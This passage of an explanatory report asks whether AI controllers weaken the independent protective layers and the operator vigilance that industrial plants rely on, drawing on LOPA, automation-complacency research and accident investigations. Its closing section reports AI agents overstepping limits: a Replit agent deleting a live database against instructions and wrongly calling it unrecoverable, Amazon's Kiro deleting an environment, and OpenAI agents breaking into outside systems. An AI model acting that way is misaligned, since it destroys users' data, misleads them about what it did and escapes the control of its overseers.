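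Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the pressure to control AI to come from markets, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. But they concede that companies have often competed by cutting safety, as in mining, meatpacking and the steamboat trade, and that this stopped when regulation made them bear the costs. Their optimism about accidents therefore depends on regulation being enforced.

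### One careful company

The strongest reply to the optimists is that a careful company ran the Yokkaichi project on a column chosen because it suited the technology. The project had a subsidy, a year and a half to run and staff who knew the national guidelines. Yokogawa has sold this kind of AI control as a service since February 2023, and a company short of money could buy it for a less suitable process and cut the six months of review to two weeks. Published cases will tend to leave out failures, because vendors have good reason to advertise successes and plants have little reason to mention trials they abandoned after an upset.

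Even at Yokkaichi the safeguards could weaken over time. Staff told Yokogawa that if anything went wrong they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. But before the AI, normal operation meant experienced operators adjusting the column's valves by hand, and ENEOS Materials lists the retirement of experienced staff among its problems. The developers also expected automation to reduce the number of people on duty around the clock. If nobody on a shift has worked the valves for years, shutting the column down may be safer than returning to manual control.

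The plant's staff would like to use the same AI in polymerisation, which they expect to be difficult. Polymerisation gives off heat and can run out of control, so a mistake there could be more serious than one in a distillation column. One employee said the current model was 100 per cent reliable. The argument for containment is meant to hold even if the model is less reliable than that, but a company that believes the figure has less reason to keep paying for the other layers of protection.

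Optimists can answer, correctly, that a company which neglects its shutdown systems is dangerous with or without AI, but the controller affects how often the plant needs those systems. Suppose poor maintenance leaves a shutdown system failing one time in ten instead of one in 1,000. If a conventional controller fails dangerously once in 11 years, the controller and the shutdown system would fail together about once a century. With a learned controller that fails ten times as often, this would happen about once a decade. The tenfold figure is an illustration, and a learned controller may well cause fewer upsets than the operators it replaces, which would make even the badly maintained plant safer. However, a cut in steam use is not evidence that the controller causes fewer upsets.

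## Do protective layers stay independent when AI is added?

The argument that existing protection can contain AI relies on estimating the accident rate by multiplying the controller's failure rate by the shutdown system's chance of failure. This calculation leaves out faults that disable both, which could make accidents much more frequent than estimated. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about how common such faults would be.

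### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers usually do this arithmetic with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which chemical companies developed in the 1990s. The analyst takes a single scenario, such as a vessel overfilling because its controller has failed, and estimates how many times a year the upset would begin. Each layer that could stop it gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. Then:

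accidents per year = upsets per year × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

Strictly, the last term should be the chance that layer 2 fails *given that layer 1 has already failed*. LOPA uses layer 2's overall chance of failure, which is the same only if the layers are independent. For example, two dice show a double six one time in 36, but one time in six if they are glued together so that they always show the same number.

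*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), written by two of LOPA's originators and a colleague, sets out what independence requires. Two loops in the basic control system count as separate layers only if each has its own sensor, input card, processor, output card and valve. A work group, such as one operating shift, counts only once in a scenario, however many of its members might notice the problem. If the layers are not independent, analysts cannot use LOPA and need a slower method, such as a fault tree, that traces how one fault can affect several parts.

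Operators are hard to treat as an independent layer of protection even without AI. HSL (2016), the British safety regulator's laboratory, points out that the same person controls the process and responds when it goes wrong. An operator who caused an upset by misreading the state of the plant may well misread the alarm too.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a vessel has an upset once every ten years. The operator fails to stop one upset in ten, and an automatic trip, which shuts off the feed, fails one time in 100. The company then installs an AI controller that halves the number of upsets.

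| Case | Upsets a year | Operator fails | Trip fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| AI halves the upsets | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Operators also come to miss half the alarms | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00025 |
| Besides, 5% of the AI's failures disable the trip | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0595 | about 0.0015 |

If nothing else changes, the AI halves the accident frequency, from once in 10,000 years to once in 20,000. But a controller that rarely fails gives operators little practice and some reason to relax. If they now miss half the alarms, the frequency rises to 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00025 a year, or once in 4,000 years, which is two and a half times what it was without AI.

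In the last case the controller and the trip share some sensor data. This case assumes that every remaining upset is a failure of the AI, and that in 5 per cent of them the bad data also stops the trip from acting. In the other 95 per cent the trip still fails one time in 100. The trip's overall chance of failure is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, and the accident frequency is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.0595, or about 0.0015 a year. This is one accident in roughly 670 years, fifteen times the starting frequency, even though the plant has half as many upsets as before.

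If operators stay as alert as they were before the AI, the gain from halving the upsets disappears when just 1 per cent of the AI's failures also disable the trip. Making the trip ten times as reliable in the last case lowers the accident frequency by only about 14 per cent, because the shared fault causes nearly all the remaining accidents. On these numbers, whether the AI makes the plant safer depends much more on the trip's independence from it than on how well it controls the vessel.

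It is unclear whether 5 per cent is realistic, because nobody seems to have published a measured figure for a learned controller. Reliability engineers often assume that a few per cent of failures in duplicate parts affect both parts at once, and a controller and a trip should have less in common than two identical sensors do.

Bridges and colleagues also say that each input to a LOPA is typically uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and that results below one in 10,000 a year are "meaningless and not supportable". The example starts at that limit, so the method could not detect a halving of the frequency. Bridges and colleagues trust LOPA more for comparing options, and a fifteenfold increase is at least larger than the usual uncertainty.

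Their reason for distrusting very small results is also relevant to AI. The errors in the inputs don't cancel out, because the same managers, budgets and maintenance staff determine how reliable every layer is, so the layers tend to get worse together. As evidence, they say that licensing studies for nuclear plants put the risk of a meltdown at one in a million per reactor-year, whereas they count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because it sets licensing calculations against reactors of every type and country, and three of the eight meltdowns are unpublished. But the five published ones still give a rate of about one per 1,800 reactor-years.

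### How layers have failed together

At Buncefield, one stuck gauge disabled the level display and all three alarms, so it would have been a serious mistake to count the display and the alarms as separate layers. The gauge was far less reliable than any analysis would have assumed. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, it had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August 2005, about once a week.

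The high-level switch, the tank's last automatic protection, was a better design in principle because it did not use the gauge. But it could pass a test and then be left unable to work. To test it, staff lifted a lever that set off the alarm circuit as a full tank would. If the lever was not padlocked afterwards, it could drop to a lower position that disabled the switch. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

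The gauge and the switch failed for different mechanical reasons, so a component-by-component check might have passed them as independent. But they were linked through the people responsible for them. One contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. When managers learned in April 2004 that the tank's previous switch was not working, they kept using the tank for about three months until a new switch arrived. A busy petrol tank nearby had gone without one for at least nine months.

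The control-room screen also had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this. JRC, the European Commission's research service, reports that the gauging system could raise an alarm when a tank's level did not move as intended, but that staff seem not to have set it up correctly for Tank 912. This alarm might have detected the stuck gauge, though it ran on the same system as the gauge.

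An accident like this shows that layers can fail together, but not how often they do. Data on relief valves come closer to giving a rate. Bridges and colleagues describe checks by several companies, which found that relief valves failed on demand between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the time. Many of these valves have a hand-operated isolation valve on the same pipe, and the companies found it wrongly closed between 1 and 4 per cent of the time, even where it was tagged to stay open. A maintenance mistake was therefore often more likely to disable the protection than a fault in the relief valve itself. Because of this, the committee that wrote the industry's guidance told sites to assume that relief valves with an isolation valve fail one time in ten until they could prove a lower rate.

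### Eleven safeguards at Shell Monaca

The Shell Polymers plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene. On 4 June 2025 one of the furnaces exploded as staff were bringing it back into service. CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) puts the property damage at $95 million.

*Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026), a trade-press account, summarises the board's report. Shell had isolated the furnace for cleaning by closing two motor-operated valves in series between it and a downstream tower. Four other furnaces were still sending flammable gas to that tower. During the restart, a process control engineer who had never done this job opened a valve by mistake, which left both valves open. Gas flowed backwards into the furnace, where the pilot flames were lit, and exploded six minutes after the engineer's command. Fifteen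 employees had to leave the area.

Either of the two closed valves in series could hold the gas back alone, but one person could open both from the same screen, so a single misunderstanding was enough to remove both barriers. The screen showed three nearly identical valves whose tags differed only in the last digit, and it had no confirmation step. It was part of the safety instrumented system, which is supposed to be separate from everyday control.

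Shell's own hazard studies had identified the backflow of gas as a potentially fatal explosion risk, and it relied on 11 controls to prevent it. All 11 were administrative, meaning they worked only if managers and workers knew the policy and followed it. Under Bridges and colleagues' rule about work groups, 11 instructions to much the same people are closer to one layer than to 11. Treating them as independent would give an implausibly low risk: if each failed one time in ten, all of them would fail together once in 100 billion attempts. The company that licensed the furnace technology had supplied engineered protection against backflow, but Shell had not set up its control panel for use when staff reopened the isolation valves.

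The CSB recommended that Shell look for other hazards in the unit that had only administrative controls, and replace those controls with a safer design or an engineered control wherever an accident could kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial damage. It also asked for engineered protection against backflow in every mode of furnace operation.

In the two accidents, the faults that linked the protective layers came from shared instruments, contractors, screens and assumptions about procedure. The published accounts don't mention AI, but it could enter a plant through any of these, which suggests where to look for it.

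### How AI could join the layers

A learned controller usually performs better with more data, so its developers have a reason to give it every available reading, including those from the trip's sensor. If that sensor begins to read low, the controller may let the liquid level rise, and the trip will not act because it relies on the same reading. A conventional controller with a separate sensor would have kept the level steady, so the fault would have caused no harm before the next test. The same thing can happen if engineers use a model to estimate a broken instrument's reading and feed the estimate to both the controller and the alarm.

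Many suppliers sell the basic control system and the safety system as a package. If one AI tool writes the logic for both, both may contain the same error about the process, just as the generated tests in the PLCWorld experiments repeated the mistakes of the programs they were checking. CISA advises owners to demand a list of the components in each product, including how AI is embedded and where the models come from. An engineer could compare the lists for a controller and a safety trip to see whether both depend on the same model.

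AI can also set alarm limits. CISA expects software thresholds to move over time from fixed values to anomaly detection, in which a model learns what is normal and flags departures from it. This could catch faults that a fixed limit misses. But if an AI controller slowly pushes a reactor to run hotter, a detector retrained on recent data will learn that the higher temperature is normal. The process and its alarm then drift upwards together. A fixed limit has the advantage of staying where it is until somebody deliberately moves it, though at Buncefield any member of the control-room staff could have done that. (The investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident.)

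Maintenance of the trip itself is the route people are most likely to overlook. For equipment that sits idle between tests, engineers approximate the probability of failure on demand as half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. A trip that fails 0.02 times a year and is tested every year has a probability of 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, the value in the worked example. If planning software extends the interval to three years, with no change to the trip, the probability rises to 0.03 and accidents become three times as frequent.

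An AI model that plans the testing of safety trips has little data to learn from, because a seized trip valve looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to close it. Its records may show no fault for years. An AI-written calibration procedure with the wrong range would be worse if technicians used it on the sensors of both the controller and the trip. CISA's guidance does not report any plant letting AI schedule its trip tests.

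### What physical separation can block

Engineers who trust existing protection can reasonably answer many of these concerns by pointing to hard-wired trips. The simplest kind has its own sensor and cable, connected to a relay or a small dedicated logic unit that cuts power to a valve, which a spring then closes. It has no network connection, so a model can't send it a false value, an agent can't rewrite its logic and a vendor can't update it remotely. After Buncefield, investigators called for independent overfill protection of this kind.

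This would remove most of the danger in the last row of the worked example. If the trip shares nothing with the AI, accidents fall from about 0.0015 a year to 0.00025. That is still two and a half times the rate without AI, because separating the trip doesn't help operators notice alarms. To return to the original rate, the company would need another protective layer or a trip that fails about one time in 250 instead of one in 100.

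A partial separation can still leave the AI and the trip relying on the same sensor reading. The one-way data flow that CISA favours protects the trip from commands, but it does not keep the two independent if the outgoing data includes the trip's own sensor reading and the AI's output still influences the process, for instance through an operator who follows its advice. In principle, engineers can fix this cheaply by withholding that reading from the controller and using it only to check the controller's sensor, with an alarm if the two disagree.

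Separation doesn't protect against bad maintenance either. A relief valve contains no software, yet people left its isolation valve closed up to 4 per cent of the time. If an AI system drafts the work order and omits the step that reopens the isolation valve, the protection is lost even if the valve and the AI system are completely separate. A trip also can't act on a hazard that its designers left out, or in an operating mode that nobody set it up for, as at Monaca. An AI-drafted hazard study that omits a scenario or specifies the wrong limit may therefore weaken a trip years before anyone builds it.

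Analysts could deal with some of these remaining links by extending the rule about work groups, so that all the layers one AI system advises on, sets or schedules count as a single layer. In the worked example, an operator who relies on the AI's advice would then get no credit. With a fully separate trip, the estimate would be 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 accidents a year, five times the figure without AI, and the company would have to add a layer to make up the difference. This would make AI more expensive to install, and would sometimes be too harsh, since an operator with an independent display and regular drills still provides some protection.

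The fairer solution is to measure how well each layer works once the AI is in use, but few companies can do this. Bridges and colleagues write that most of the companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms, so a rise in missed alarms from one in ten to one in two could go unnoticed. They also want companies to report a near miss whenever a test finds a layer out of action or an upset reaches the last one or two layers. They think there should be 20 to 100 such reports for every accident that causes a loss, and estimate that the industry currently has about two. HSE's review of overfill analyses for fuel tanks found that companies were inconsistent in how they treated links between the cause of an upset and the layers meant to stop it, even though the equipment was as simple as a tank, a gauge and a switch.

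## Can people supervise an automated plant?

An AI controller that prevents upsets can still make accidents more frequent if the operators who rely on it start to miss alarms. Psychologists began studying whether people become that inattentive, mostly in pilots and process operators, long before machine learning reached control rooms.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noticed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

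Taking over is hard because skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Someone who has spent years watching a controller may have become a novice again, unable to tell whether the oscillation comes from a fault or from their own corrections. They also have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge adds that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which an operator who has to take over suddenly can't do.

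Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Yokkaichi could face the same problem once the operators who vetted the AI's valve settings have retired.

Watching an automated plant is also hard, because even a highly motivated person can monitor a display effectively for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. An old remedy is to make operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

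Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the operator's job. A company installs a computer because it controls the process better than a person can, then asks a person to check that it is doing so properly. If the computer uses more readings and responds faster than the operator can, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge therefore thought a computer that needs detailed checking should use methods, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. A learned controller that combines 200 readings would be extremely hard for an operator to follow.

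Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a vessel has a slow leak, the controller keeps the level steady by letting in more liquid, and the level starts to fall only when the inlet valve is fully open. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to detect such unusual corrections and to fail obviously.

### How well people watch

Automation complacency is when people who have come to rely on an automated system monitor it less well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Their volunteers had to keep a marker on target, manage fuel and watch engine gauges in a simple flight simulation. A program was supposed to detect and correct faults on the gauges, and the volunteers had to step in when it missed one.

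For some volunteers, the program caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or nine out of 16. For others, it alternated between the two. Volunteers with the alternating program detected 82 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with a constant program detected only 33 per cent. Surprisingly, people whose program always caught nine faults were hardly more watchful than those whose program always caught 14.

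In a second experiment, the volunteers' only job was to monitor the gauges. They detected faults very efficiently, and varying the program's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this setting therefore depended on having other tasks to do. A company that installs an AI controller and gives the operator a second unit to run would create much the same conditions for complacency.

Automation bias is the related habit of relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person does the wrong thing because the machine recommended it. In a 2010 review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias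 affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. They also found automation bias in teams, so asking a colleague to check the AI's advice may help less than one would expect.

Experience seems to give some protection against wrong advice from a machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

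The problem also occurs with language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for those given sound advice. No comparable trial with licensed plant operators seems to have been published. Operators do have an advantage over these doctors, because they can often tell within minutes from the plant's response that an action was wrong.

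### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Automation might only collect readings, or it might also work out what they mean, recommend an action or carry the action out. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that automating more of a job improves routine work but makes things worse when the automation fails, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

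Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees within each experiment and correlated the ranks with performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for doing the job by hand after the automation failed. These figures measure how consistently performance changed, not how much.

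The drop in recovery was much steeper, at −0.90, in experiments where the higher degree of automation chose the action and the lower one only helped people understand the situation. This fits Bainbridge's argument well, because deciding what to do keeps a person thinking about the process. The result would favour software that alerts operators to a suspect gauge over software that tells them which valve to close. But only two of those experiments measured recovery, and the same Berlin research group ran both.

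In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show little sign of the effect. They see no good reason to apply the rest to complex plants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested the idea on licensed nuclear crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator with varying amounts of automation. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

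Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment should have tested a failure of the automation. Instead, a valve would not close, while the software guiding the crew through the procedure kept working correctly. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important at a given moment, but the danger usually comes from not knowing what those readings are. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further removed from the process as automation increased.

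The nuclear experiment is closer to a real plant than anything in the meta-analysis, and it suggests that reliable automation can leave a trained crew better able to deal with broken equipment. But it does not test what happens when the automation itself is wrong, such as when an AI adviser sounds sure of a false diagnosis, so the result is not very reassuring.

### Losing the skill

Evidence on skill loss from AI is scarce, and the best-known case comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. Each doctor had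 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so some of the drop may be due to doctors being tired or hurried. If the loss of skill is real, it happened within a few months to doctors who still did almost half their examinations without help. An operator whose column has run automatically for four years gets much less practice than those doctors did.

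Manual skills may last longer than mental ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various automated systems switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge had expected physical and mental skills to fade alike. If plant operators resemble these pilots, a company that lets them practise only moving valves will be training the skill they are least likely to lose.

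### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

The operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received far too many warnings. The Health and Safety Executive's 1997 report describes a Sunday-morning thunderstorm that disrupted several units at once. In the unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products, a valve meant to let liquid out of a column stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators tried to keep the unit running. Over about five hours, liquid backed up and passed through the relief system into a drum on the line to the flare.

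The drum overfilled, and liquid entered a corroded outlet pipe designed for gas. The pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1:23 p.m. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and repairs cost around £48 million. The company had earlier changed the system for emptying the drum without properly assessing the effects.

In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is faster than anyone can read, understand and act on them. The alarms were also poorly prioritised, and no screen gave an overview of the process, which might have shown that liquid was going in and not coming out. The operators were overloaded more than complacent, and software that grouped the alarms or tracked the total liquid could have helped a great deal.

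### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Nine years later, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had the opposite problem. The final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, and no one in the control room notices |
| 2:41 and 2:54 p.m. | The server that runs it fails, then the backup server |
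| 3:05 p.m. | A high-voltage line sags into a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 and 3:41 p.m. | Two more high-voltage lines disconnect |
| 4:06 p.m. | A fourth line disconnects, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio |
| 4:13 p.m. | The blackout is largely complete |

The operators made an omission error by taking the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff saw nothing on their own system to support the calls and discounted them. Technicians knew that the servers had failed, and they restarted one but did not check with the operators whether the alarms had come back. The operators did not realise that their system was faulty until about 3:42, nearly an hour and a half after the alarms stopped.

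The regional coordinator should have provided a second check. Its software for estimating the state of the grid had been giving bad results since about midday. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. The task force thought that cutting off roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have stopped the cascade, but operators who think the grid is healthy won't cut off a city's power. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy for poor tree-cutting and inadequate training, so people who hold the organisational view can reasonably cite this accident as evidence too.

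### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Uber had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It could not classify anyone away from a crossing as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

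The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. They had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever their own system was driving. The employee had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the journey. She looked up about a second before the collision.

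The Board found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It also cited Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of its test drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. The employee had driven this route 73 times with the system on. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the camera inside the car. Uber had created nearly ideal conditions for complacency and relied on one person to resist it. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

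### People also miss things without automation

The Texas City operators were running their tower by hand when they overfilled it, so comparing a complacent supervisor of an automated plant with a perfectly alert one is unfair. Bainbridge herself suspected that people running a process manually notice changes in the readings they are using, but may be as poor as supervisors at noticing changes in the others. She cites an experiment in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

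The 1993 experiment looks less alarming when the faults caught by the program are counted too. Volunteers who did all three jobs by hand missed roughly a quarter of the gauge faults. When the program caught 14 of 16 faults and a complacent person caught a third of the rest, together they missed only about 8 per cent. With the poorer program they missed about 29 per cent, which is no better than working by hand. So complacency can cancel the benefit of a mediocre system, but a good system with a complacent supervisor can still miss far fewer faults than a person working without automation.

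Research on partly automated cars, which millions of people now supervise, is also inconclusive. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies showing unhealthy levels of mental workload and others showing levels much like those of ordinary driving.

The British psychologist Neville Moray questioned whether "complacency" is the right word. An operator with many things to watch should look most often at those most likely to go wrong. An operator who seldom checks a very reliable machine, and so misses its one failure, may have divided their attention as well as anyone could. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often. Most studies have only counted missed failures.

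Moray's argument is a good reason not to blame operators, but it doesn't make the plant safer. The best division of attention also depends on how often the machine fails and how bad a missed failure would be. Operators can learn how often an ordinary pump fails, but a vendor may replace an AI model overnight. Experience with last year's version may not help much in predicting how often this week's will fail, so even a sensible operator could be checking too rarely.

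### What might help

**Manual practice.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Half an hour of manual control in a 12-hour shift would reduce an AI controller's running time by only about 4 per cent, though each changeover carries some risk of an upset. Simulators are safer, and a plant that trained its controller in one already has a model to build on. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems. Casner's results with pilots are consistent with this advice.

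**Varied reliability.** Volunteers watched an unreliable program more closely when its performance changed, but no sensible company would make its safety software less reliable on purpose. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer with artificial failures. A company could use the gentler method of handing the job back to operators now and then. Parasuraman and two colleagues reported in 1996 that people who did the gauge task by hand for ten minutes partway through were better afterwards at catching the program's misses. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of fake weapons among the real bags and show the screener straight afterwards that they were a test. A plant could test its operators with false AI advice in the same way, as long as the advice could not change a valve's setting.

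**Explanations.** *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes designers' long-held aim of letting operators see directly what automation is responsible for, what its goal is and what effect it is having. This makes sense for an automatic controller, because a display of its target and remaining valve travel might reveal a hidden leak. It is less clear that written justifications for advice help, since Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

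In another 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested forced checks, which made people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. These checks reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. They also take time. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Forced checks therefore suit maintenance plans and hazard studies, where an engineer has hours, much better than a plant upset with alarms going off.

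**Fewer alarms.** British industry guidance treats about ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset as the most an operator can manage. The Milford Haven crew received alarms at about 25 times that rate. Removing useless alarms is probably the least controversial remedy here, and it doesn't need AI. If a company does use a model to suppress alarms, a quiet screen could mean that the plant is healthy, that the model is suppressing too much, or that the program has stopped. FirstEnergy's operators could not tell a healthy grid from a failed alarm program. A simple separate signal showing that the alarm system is still running, with its own alarm if it stops, would remove part of that doubt.

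None of these remedies gives an operator more time. Bainbridge preferred an automatic shutdown to a human takeover where a process can be shut down simply and cheaply. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever the expense. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

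## What the record and the forecasts show so far

As of late November 2026, no published investigation seems to have named an AI system as a cause of a major accident at a refinery, chemical works, nuclear plant or power grid. But AI has contributed to deaths elsewhere, AI coding tools have disrupted online services, and AI agents have broken into computer systems without authorisation. Some of these cases are much more relevant to industrial plants than others.

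### Physical harm

Most deaths involving machine-learned control have happened on roads, where the same software drives many vehicles. The Uber crash in Tempe was one case. In April 2024, the American road safety regulator reported that it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part.

One death happened at an industrial site. In November 2023 a robot at a South Korean vegetable-packing plant crushed a technician against a conveyor, apparently because it did not distinguish him from a box of peppers. Industrial robots have killed people in this way for decades, and the press reports don't establish whether this one used machine learning.

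AI doesn't feature in the main recent example of grid failure either. On 28 April 2025 most of Spain and Portugal lost power. The European expert panel that investigated found that a rapid rise in voltage had disconnected one generator after another.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database can't settle the question, because they depend mainly on press reports. If a machine-learning controller destabilised a distillation column and the safety system shut the column down, journalists would probably never hear of it.

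### Outages from AI coding tools

AI coding tools have a clearer record of causing trouble. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American investor, was trying out an agent made by the software company Replit when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. The agent deleted the environment it was working on and rebuilt it, and a cost-tracking service for customers in part of mainland China was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer had wider access than intended and that any tool could have caused the same outage.

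In March 2026, after several failures on Amazon's shopping site, the same newspaper reported that an internal briefing note listed changes made with generative AI among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

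The same argument over blame is likely after an industrial accident. Amazon is right that excessive access let Kiro do the damage, and a careless contractor with that access would be dangerous too. But few engineers would delete a whole environment to make a small change, so the tool also contributed to the damage.

The wiki case is closest to what might go wrong at a plant. Many plants have out-of-date drawings and procedures, and a maintenance planner who asks a language model about a valve may get an answer based on one of them. Amazon could undo its changes within hours, but a plant cannot undo a burst vessel.

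### Agents that got into outside systems

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered or attacked outside systems without permission. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. AzerNEWS's *AI experts warn of potential major cyberattack in coming months*, citing other newspapers, mentions OpenAI agents that targeted RubyGems, a service for software developers, and an agent that hacked a government website connected with Australia's healthcare system. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN also reports attacks on US government department portals.

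None of these accounts describes physical damage. The incidents are still relevant to plants because agents took steps that nobody had asked for, which until recently was mostly a theoretical worry. Agents could not reach a hard-wired shutdown system, but they might reach a controller if a company had connected its plant network to its office network for convenience.

### Accidents that needed no AI

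Industrial plants still have major accidents of familiar kinds. On 26 May 2026 a storage tank ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington. The rupture released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot caustic liquid that breaks down wood into pulp, and killed 11 employees.

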